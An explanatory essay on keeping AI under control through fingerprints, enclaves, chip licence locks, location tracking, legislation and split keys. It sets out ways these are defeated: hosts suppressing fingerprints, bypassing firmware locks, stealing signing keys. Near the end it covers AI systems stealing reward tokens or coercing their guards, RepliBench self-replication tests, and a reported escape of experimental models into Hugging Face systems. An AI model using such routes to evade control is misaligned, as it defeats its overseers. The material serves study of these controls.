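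The attacks exploit properties that the fingerprints can't easily do without. A model that has memorised an answer assigns it an unusually high probability, so the host can detect this and steer the model to a different answer. Weaker training would make the fingerprints less conspicuous, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily. Other fingerprinting methods leave the model unchanged and search for odd questions that only this model answers in a particular way. These questions look like gibberish, so the host can recognise and refuse them.

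One of the eight methods that failed completely is the one that fitted 24,576 fingerprints into a model. The tests used only 16 or 128 fingerprints, but using more helps little if the host can suppress them all in the same way. The chance of detection in the deposit calculation would then be close to zero, and no deposit would deter cheating.

A host can also suppress fingerprints by combining several models. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ran models in groups of three and favoured words that were likely under more than one model. A fingerprint's answer is normally likely under only one, so this attack suppressed every fingerprint from the three methods they tested. A second attack, in which the models evaluated each other's complete answers, suppressed between 78% and 100% of fingerprints on average. The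 quality of ordinary answers mostly stayed the same or improved.

Running three models takes more computing power than running one, and the attack needs models of similar ability. These were easy to find in the experiments, which used public models with seven or eight billion weights. A thief with a stolen copy of the world's best model would have nothing comparable to combine it with. Nasery and colleagues excluded help from comparable models in their tests, so their results are more relevant to that thief.

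Researchers are still looking for fingerprints that last. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a hidden signature over many answers, so the owner can reconstruct it even if some questions fail. This lowered average accuracy on standard tests by at most 0.02. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and asks questions with a restricted set of answers, which makes the replies easier to compare. It still describes checking a deployed model's origin as a critical unsolved challenge. For now, a fingerprint can expose a careless host but may not expose one who knows the research.

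### Agents that hold their own keys

All these schemes try to keep a person in control of an AI system, but some developers have used the same tools to lock people out. In October 2024, developers from the AI group Nous Research and the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots put an AI agent in charge of an account on X. A program in an enclave changed the passwords for the account and its email address to ones that no person knew, and created the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Outsiders could use attestation to check which program held these secrets. The developers had set the program to release the passwords after a delay.

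Spore.fun, which started two months later, applied the idea to a population of agents. Each agent ran in an enclave with its own wallet and had to earn the money for its server. A successful agent could start modified "offspring", and an unsuccessful one was supposed to shut down. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong published a case study of the project in 2025. In a related study, Hu and colleagues interviewed people involved in building such agents and described a conflict in the idea. Users can trust that no developer will secretly interfere with an agent, but nobody can step in to correct the mistakes its language model makes.

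People can stop an agent even if nobody can use its key. The enclave keeps the key secret, but the server's operator can still switch the agent off, and X can suspend its account. Many agents also send requests to a large model on another company's server, and that company can refuse them. Switching off the server doesn't recover the money in the agent's wallet, and if the only copy of the key is in that enclave, the money may be lost permanently.

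The power to update the software matters just as much. A developer who can install a new version without anyone else's approval can install one that releases the key, so the agent isn't really independent. If nobody can install a new version, any mistake in the program is permanent. Requiring a group of people to approve each update would avoid both problems, but it would make them the agent's custodians. Anyone who can break the enclave can still take the key without the group's approval.

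### Can anyone own an advanced AI?

In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that no token or contract could establish ownership of an advanced AI. To own something intangible, he says, a person must show that they control it, and controlling an AI requires understanding how it makes decisions and predicting what it will do. Nobody can predict every decision of a system more intelligent than they are, since anyone who could would be at least as intelligent as the system. He concludes that nobody can control, and therefore own, an AI that performs at or above the human level.

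Yampolskiy's argument requires more of owners than property normally does. A farmer can own a bull without understanding its mind or knowing which way it will run. Owning something usually means having the right to use it, sell it and keep others away from it. Someone who holds the only key to a model's weights can do all three, even if the model's answers baffle them. The argument is a better reason to doubt that the owner can keep the system's behaviour safe, which is a separate problem.

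His points about theft are harder to answer. He notes that AI models are easy to steal, and that a thief can alter a stolen model until its owner can no longer identify it. The attacks on fingerprints support him. He also considers letting the original developer prove ownership by revealing secret details of the training, such as the order of the data and earlier versions of the weights. He objects that a thief could train the model further and produce later versions that the owner has never seen. But the real owner could probably still show the earlier history, which the thief would lack. Even an owner who wins the dispute might not regain control, because a thief who returns the model may have kept copies.

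If an agent runs in an enclave and holds its own key, someone could buy the token that names them as its owner and still be unable to read its data, spend its money or change its instructions, even if nothing has been stolen. The same would be true of a simple program in that enclave, so the problem doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence.

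## Chips that need a signed licence to run, 2023 to today

Unlike a lock on one model's weights, a lock in the chip would cover every model that runs on it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. The US government already restricts which countries may buy these chips. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed chips that would stop working after the sale if the owner lacked permission to use them.

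### Programs that come with a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. The proof shows that the program has a particular property, whoever wrote it, whereas the signature a game console requires before running a program shows only that the manufacturer approved it.

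Suppose the rule is that every program must eventually stop, and a program counts down from a thousand and stops at zero. Its proof could state that the number falls by one on each pass and that the program ends when the number reaches zero. The chip can confirm both statements by inspecting the code without running it. The checker can be small and simple because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one for a complicated program may take great ingenuity. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to find the proofs. Their example rules included shutting down after a set time and running only in permitted places.

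The rules are hard to write. "Stops within an hour" can be defined mathematically, but nobody has yet defined "does not help anyone build a weapon" that way. Even with a definition, proving that a network with billions of weights meets it is far beyond current methods. Later proposals no longer require a proof. They cover only whether the chip works, and a regulator decides who gets permission.

### Petrie's offline licence

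In January 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a mechanism called offline licensing. A chip would need a signed licence for a limited amount of work and would stop once it had done that work. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could obtain the licence on another computer and transfer it to the chip.

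The researcher James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned this into a design that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating their firmware. Each licence is a small file with the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file, and the firmware contains the public key for checking the signature. The chip then goes through these steps:

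1. When it starts, it looks for a licence with a valid signature and its own identification number.
2. It compares the licence number with the highest one it has used so far, and accepts only a higher number.
3. It permanently records the new number and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. It works normally while the counter goes down with every clock cycle.
5. At zero it stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

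Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, uses this up in

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip running continuously would need about 54 of these licences a year. Suppose a company buys a thousand chips for a data centre in Malaysia and then secretly ships them to China. An inspector finds the racks empty, and the regulator stops issuing licences. Nobody has to find the chips or send them a message. They stop within a week unless the company has saved some licences.

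The counter measures time regardless of what the chip is doing, so a one-week licence covers a week of weather forecasting or a week of training a dangerous model. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the scheme is only meant to turn chips on or off.

Short licences give the regulator quicker control, but the chip has to record each one where its owner can't erase the record. Petrie suggests using electronic fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and lasted 6.8 days, 100 fuses would run out in less than two years. To make them last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and a smuggled chip could keep working for that long after the regulator had cut off its owner. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip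 loses any unused allowance when it powers off.

A chip without enough fuses could instead generate a random number each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to get a new signature from the regulator after every restart.

### Getting past the firmware

The offline licence is an access check that an owner can't simply delete, because the chip starts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie reviews the other ways of defeating it and worries most about any that would work cheaply on thousands of chips.

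The owner could bypass the lock by reinstalling firmware from before it was added, since those versions also carry a genuine signature. To prevent this, the chip has to keep a permanent record of the lowest version it will accept. Someone must raise that number after the update, and the regulator must confirm the change through attestation, which researchers have forged on some other processors. A single faulty version can undo the lock indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it.

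Nvidia once made a mistake of this kind. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a test version of its driver that lifted the limit, and in 2022 a mining company found a way around the limit on later cards. Petrie expects an offline licence to be simpler than the mining limit, because the chip doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. That would leave fewer places for bugs, but a company could still release the wrong file by mistake.

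A stolen signing key would be worse, because a thief with the regulator's key could sign unlimited licences for every chip, and a thief with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that has no lock. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators on each licence, but the manufacturer's key would remain a single secret that an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal. In 2022 hackers stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and other people soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. Those certificates could not sign chip firmware, but the theft shows that a leading chip designer can lose this kind of secret.

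An owner might also tamper with the counter, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the clock signal so that the allowance runs down too slowly. The chip could compare several clocks and cancel the remaining allowance if they differ. Other attacks would keep the chip from checking whether the counter has reached zero, or disable the part that makes the chip stop. How hard these attacks are depends on chip details that manufacturers don't publish.

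Stockpiling licences needs no technical skill. An owner can request more than they need and save the rest, and 54 unused licences would run a chip for a year after the regulator refused to issue more. Petrie proposes requiring evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

Petrie accepts that a firmware lock can't withstand someone who physically alters the hardware. He expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, though he gives no prices. Attacks on other hardware only partly support these expectations. The Xbox One break was hard to repeat, but cheap equipment was enough to defeat server enclaves.

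Petrie's time estimates are rough, because he had no access to the chips' internal designs. He thought engineers could produce a demonstration in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. A stronger version built into the hardware would take two to four years. From a short product document, he concluded that Nvidia's H100 already has the main protections the lock requires, but the number of free fuses isn't listed there. He didn't build the lock, so nobody has tried to break it. He recommends paying outside researchers to look for flaws before anyone relies on it.

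### Chips already sold

A firmware lock could in principle reach chips that are already in data centres, but the owners would have to install it, and the update has no benefit for them and adds a way for their machines to stop. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment when a company next applies to buy chips. These measures might well persuade a large cloud company. They mean little to a smuggler, who has no warranty and a strong reason to keep the old firmware, so the update would mostly reach the owners who need the least monitoring.

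Manufacturers could build the lock into new chips, but old chips would still work without it. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. If that continued for four years, the chips in use today would provide less than 4% of the total. By then, old chips wouldn't give a country the large share of the world's computing power it needs to lead in AI. But a group could still use them to train one harmful model, since that takes a certain amount of computing power regardless of the world total, and the amount tends to fall as developers find more efficient methods.

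### Thousands of locks in one chip

The firmware lock has single points of failure. For example, an owner who bypasses its one licence check has an unrestricted chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small locks, called "security blocks", into the chip's circuits. Each one controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right.

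A block's allowance is zero whenever the power comes on. The block creates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, which the chip's owner sends to whoever has authority to approve the chip. That party signs a reply valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

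As with a challenge-and-response dongle, recording an old reply doesn't help an attacker. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about one in 10^25. The block stores only a public key, as a game console does.

Petrie calls the block a "deadman's switch", the name for a handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. A chip that ran until it received a stop signal would be easier to build but much less useful, because the authoriser may not know where a stolen chip is, and the thief can disconnect it from the internet or put it in a shielded room where no signal arrives. Early pay-TV cards had the same weakness. Disconnecting a chip that has a security block only makes it stop sooner.

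A broken connection also stops honest owners from running their chips. Petrie proposes letting licences last for days to allow time for repairs, and using satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices in an emergency.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie's calculation for the nonces assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, and two licences a day for every block. That would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Ordinary servers could produce these signatures, but the signing key would be in constant use and could not stay in a vault.

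### What it would take to unlock a chip

Defenders of computer systems usually have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this. Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of bypassing all of them is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37% with 1,000 blocks, and

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005% with 10,000.

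This probably overstates the protection, because an attacker may not need every block. Manufacturers routinely sell AI chips with defective sections switched off, and an attacker might also switch off sections they failed to unlock or damaged in the attempt.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. If the blocks share a design flaw, one trick might open them all, and a disturbance in the power supply could affect many at once. Petrie would therefore mix several independently designed types of block and vary the timing of their checks. A stolen signing key would open every block that accepts it, so he would use different keys for different batches of chips and require several parties to sign.

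Physically altering the chip looks much harder here than with the firmware lock. The most common focused ion beam machines can't accurately rewire features as small as those on today's AI chips. An attacker would have to make thousands of precise cuts in each chip without damaging the necessary circuits right next to them. They could instead look for a way to use the chip that avoids the blocks, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every route through the chip passes through several of them.

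One of the extra block types uses no cryptography, in case someone finds a weakness in the signature method. The block and the authoriser share a secret list of 10,000 random bits. To request a licence, the block sends 50 randomly chosen positions, and the authoriser replies with the bits at those positions. Petrie calculates that after five years of roughly monthly licences, an owner who had recorded every reply would know at most half of the list. They would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, and trying all of the roughly 2^25 combinations would take about a year at one guess per second.

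That estimate seems too high. If the owner can get a new request after each wrong guess, some requests will mostly cover bits they already know. The owner knows each requested bit half the time and guesses correctly half of the rest, so each bit has a three-quarters chance of being right. The average chance per attempt is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one or two seconds per attempt, success would take three to six weeks on average. A longer delay between attempts would fix this, but outside testing should catch this kind of error before any chips are made.

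The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, several times the price of an H100. Petrie doesn't estimate the cost of bypassing the blocks, so it isn't clear whether the project could afford it. Locking chips still favours the defender economically more than locking weights does, because training a large model requires unlocking thousands of chips, and an attack that needs delicate work on each one becomes very expensive.

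A state that helps design or manufacture the chips is harder to defend against, because it could weaken the blocks before they leave the factory. As a defence, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design.

All of this is still only a proposal. Thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's work. Each round of requests would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and owners who keep their machines off the internet may suspect that the data contains more than random numbers. The blocks can't be added to existing chips, and new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use.

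### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Politicians have mostly pursued the easier goal of finding out where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the reply took.

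Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. If it is there, its reply could arrive in a little over three milliseconds. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds, so a properly signed reply that arrives within ten was not signed by a chip in Shenzhen. The owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Real networks are slower and less direct, so the method shows roughly which country a chip is in, but not which building.

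An owner could defeat the check by extracting the chip's signing key and answering from another computer in Kuala Lumpur. They could also disconnect the chip from the internet and not answer, but this would at least make the regulator suspicious, which may be enough to start an investigation. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, describes shipments of up to 10,000 chips through companies that then disappear. An early warning could help stop the next shipment.

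A chip that fails its location check keeps computing as before. American officials can block further sales to its owner or prosecute people within their reach, but they can't seize a chip from a data centre in China. Disabling it remotely would also require a licence lock.

### Foster's boot lock and the dispute over kill switches

In spring 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, was preparing a bill to make regulators write two sets of rules, one for tracking exported chips and one to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* points out that a startup lock is much harder to build than tracking. Foster intended to work out the details with the chip makers. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members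 introduced that May, was about the chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American tracking proposals and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

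Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors for remote access or control, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In the same article, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing changes to chips for better location tracking. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote in a blog post that its chips do not and should not have kill switches, and that building them in "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

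Part of this argument concerns secrecy, since a hidden backdoor deceives the buyer. A licence lock like Petrie's would be public, so the buyer would know about it before paying. But a foreign government could still use it to stop the buyer's machines, which is presumably what worried Beijing. Reber's warning about hackers also applies to such a lock, because anyone who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key would eventually stop every chip that depends on it.

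Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. They also want to promote Chinese chip makers, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of a kill switch contributed. Still, the episode shows that even a proposal to track chips can lose their maker some trust abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

The Senate version of the Chip Security Act gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips (U.S. Congress). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters cited a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

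In June, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered a longer text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Timed replies to a landmark server would qualify, as would regular on-site inspections or sworn statements from a trusted American company that it still has all its chips. Some chips might therefore need no tracking technology.

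| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline after the Act becomes law |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | 270 days |
| Final rule takes effect on exports | 1 year |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after that review |

Under one clause, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or changes to hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, because it leaves open what other laws might allow. Still, it gives little support to a regulator who wants Petrie's off-switch.

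The Act's reviews must estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale, a figure that Petrie's papers don't give. The main requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it would do little about chips already abroad that stay with their present owners. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

By November 2026 the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Pressure to pass them grew that month because of Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged a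 relationship with one of its former executives. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include the measures in the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported this, citing people close to the negotiations, who said the texts had changed very little. Congress had not yet published the final bill or voted on it. The bill looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the deadlines in the June text survive and the bill becomes law this month, the tracking rule would be due by the end of 2027 and any stronger mechanism could come as late as 2030.

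### Industry objections and the sponsors' replies

Chip companies first argued that tracking would not work. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to Semafor reporting summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote that the requirements were new, unproven and perhaps unworkable.

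Supporters of the Act respond by citing Nvidia's own statements and products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites Nvidia's statement that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100s. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on this. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could show which country a chip is in.

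On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang faced a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use this software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips that Nvidia has sold.

It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. Fleet Intelligence doesn't show whether tracking is easy to fool, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against a smuggler who controls the machine. The trade associations want testing at global scale before any requirement takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. An obvious compromise would be to start with a few large customers in countries where smuggling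 is common, and the June text allows the rules to vary by region and by company.

Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security holes. The Action Fund replies that the chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding a location check is a small change. That argument is reasonable if the chip only sends a signed reply to a server, since this gives nobody control of the chip, but it would be weak for a boot lock, where a flaw could stop the machine.

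Trade groups argue in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* that tracking would drive away foreign buyers and hand the market to Chinese competitors. The sponsors reply that smuggling is what threatens America's lead. To limit the commercial damage, the June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips without tracking become a serious threat to American sales, and requires the Secretary to consider looser export limits for chips with tracking. Petrie similarly suggested in 2024 that a lock might let manufacturers sell to customers whom the export rules now exclude.

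Foster has returned to his original idea. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. If "connecting" means going online, an owner could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline and still use it. Petrie's counter would run out whether or not the chip was online, but it would have to be built into the chip before the sale or added in an update that the owner agreed to install.

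## When the weak point is the key holder or the AI system itself

Licences like Petrie's need someone to sign them, and encrypted weights need someone to keep the key. An attacker who can't break the cipher or the chip can target the signer or key holder instead. Once the system is running, the AI itself may also be an attacker.

### Stolen, lost and surrendered keys

In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary, by forging login tokens with a signing key that belonged to Microsoft. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it by 2021. A US government review board reported in 2024 that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained it.

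Owners also lose keys. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, couldn't decrypt the votes in its election because doing so required the keys of all three trustees, and one had lost his.

A court can demand a key too. In 2013 American investigators wanted the emails of one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. A court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the key that protected the traffic of all of its roughly 400,000 customers. He eventually complied and closed the service.

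Finally, the rightful holder of a key can misuse it. A chief executive with sole control of the key could keep running a model after the board ordered the company to stop.

### Splitting a key among several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that, for example, any two of three people can rebuild it but one person alone learns nothing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 6. The owner picks a random slope, say 7, and works with remainders after division by 11:

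f(x) = 6 + 7x (mod 11).

The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 9 and 5. The secret is the value at x = 0. If the first two holders combine their values, they can see that the line rises by 9 − 2 = 7 with each step. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 2 − 7 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the secret is 6.

The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 1. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that value with some slope, so all eleven remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would narrow them down. Real schemes use very large numbers, and they use a curve instead of a line when more than two people have to cooperate.

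The number of shares needed affects the risk of both theft and loss. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing any one share, each holder has a 10% chance of losing theirs, and all these events are independent.

| Who can use the key | Chance that thieves get it | Chance that the owners lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Three holders acting together | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three holders | 2.8% | 2.8% |

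The cryptographers had required all three trustees. For the repeat election they switched to two of three.

If all the holders work in one building, or keep their shares on the same brand of device, a single burglary or software flaw could expose every share, and the real risk would be higher than in the table. Rebuilding the key on a computer that somebody else controls is also risky, because that person could keep the key. Threshold signatures avoid this risk because each holder produces part of a signature with their own share, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature without the whole key ever existing in one place. This method suits chip licences but helps less with encrypted weights, which are exposed in memory once the holders agree to decrypt them.

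### The locks on nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons have carried coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s. In 1960, members of a US congressional committee visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a single young American soldier. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The crew don't get the code until the order to use the weapon arrives, and procedures require two people to handle the code. Later locks take codes of up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts, which makes guessing impractical.

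Commanders also worried about the opposite failure, in which a valid order arrives and the weapon stays locked. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set a similar lock on those missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied that such a code had ever enabled a missile. Whoever is right, operators who fear being locked out have a motive to weaken the lock, as does a company that loses money whenever its licence server is down.

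An AI model is harder to protect this way. A nuclear weapon is almost always unused, so its code can stay in a safe, whereas a commercial model answers requests all day. Someone who decrypts a model can also make as many copies as they like, while defeating the lock on a warhead gives them only that warhead.

### Key escrow and a master key for AI

A master key that let a government open or stop many companies' AI systems would resemble key escrow, in which an authority keeps copies of other people's keys. In 1993 the US government proposed escrow for telephones encrypted with the Clipper chip, and planned to split each chip's key between two federal agencies. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that, even with the key split, users could get around escrow by sending a false version of the data that police needed to find the key. The encryption still worked, and producing the false data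 took about 40 minutes of guessing.

Two decades later, police and politicians were asking for access to encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats*. Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after use so that a later theft exposes little, whereas an escrow system would have to keep the keys. Giving outsiders access also makes software more complicated and so more likely to contain flaws. A store of everybody's keys would attract the most capable attackers. They cited Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. They also asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

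Some of these objections matter less for AI. A developer has to keep a model's weights and the key to them for as long as it sells the model, so it can't delete keys after each use. If the key covers only the developer's own models and stays with the developer, no outsider gains access. The objection about complexity still applies, since any lock adds code or circuits that can fail.

The objection that a key becomes a target is strongest for a single key to every company's models or every maker's chips. States would try very hard to steal it, and the dispute between Beijing and Washington over Nvidia's H20 suggests they would also argue about who should hold it. The risk also depends on how often the holders use the key. Police want quick, secret access to many people's messages, so an escrow system would need many authorised users. Unlike the key for chip licences, an emergency key that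 officials used in public once every few years could stay in a vault.

### Power over everyone who needs the key

Whoever holds a master key has power over everyone who depends on the locked systems. In *'Kill switch'*, an Indian newspaper column, Sharma (2026) gives the example of a country whose defence system stops working because export rules oblige a foreign chip maker to switch off its chips. Sharma adds that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

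Exclusive power to run advanced AI may be more dangerous than the power to stop it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader with sole control of such systems could do without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A lock that only the leader could open would help secure that control.

The usual solution is to split the key. If a licence needs signatures from k of n holders, no group smaller than k can keep the system running, and any n − k + 1 holders can stop it by refusing to sign. Stopping the system takes five refusals in a five-of-nine scheme like the encrypted kill switch, but only three in a seven-of-nine scheme. The higher threshold makes an emergency stop easier, but it also lets three holders extort the system's users by threatening to shut it down.

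Splitting the key limits abuse by one rogue official, but it achieves little if one president appoints all nine holders or one company employs them. The holders need different employers, and preferably different governments, and arranging that is much harder than doing the mathematics.

### Paying an AI in tokens

Splitting a key does not determine how the AI system itself will behave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered using secret numbers to give a system a reason to cooperate. Its makers would generate these "cryptographic reward tokens" before starting the system and make obtaining them its final goal. They would store the tokens somewhere safe, hand them out while the system behaved, and destroy them if it tried to seize them. The system could recognise a genuine token but could not work one out for itself.

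The cryptography rules out forgery, but the AI system could get the tokens by other means. It could break into the token store, threaten the people guarding it or persuade them to release tokens early. If a person releases each token by pressing a button, the system only has to press that button, however long the secret number is. People can't do serious cryptography in their heads, so a machine always has to carry out their decision to release a token, and the system could attack that machine.

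A defender of the idea can answer that theft doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it is a worse bet than obedience. Suppose the first token is worth 1/2 to the system, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Ten tokens are then worth

1 − 1/2^10 ≈ 0.999,

and even a million tokens are worth less than 1. If a failed theft would leave the system with nothing, and cooperation would certainly earn it ten tokens, it should attempt the theft only if it is more than 99.9% sure of success.

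This works only if the system values tokens in exactly that way and trusts people to keep paying. Nobody knows how to give today's language models such a precise goal. Training rewards certain behaviour, but developers can't reliably tell what the resulting model would pursue in a new situation.

### Can an AI system get hold of a key?

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills an AI system would need to escape its owner's control. *RepliBench*, which it published in April 2025, covers obtaining money, renting servers, copying model weights and staying in operation afterwards. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent servers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks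 and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded the models were not yet a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

These were controlled tests of separate steps, and none shows a model reaching a key kept offline. A system that copies an encrypted file still lacks the key, and software can't read a device that is switched off in a safe. The results give more reason to worry about the server that runs the model, because models in Air and colleagues' experiments copied themselves when they could reach their own weights.

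In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). A key on a networked server is therefore at risk from such systems, but the breach is no evidence that they could get a key kept in a safe.

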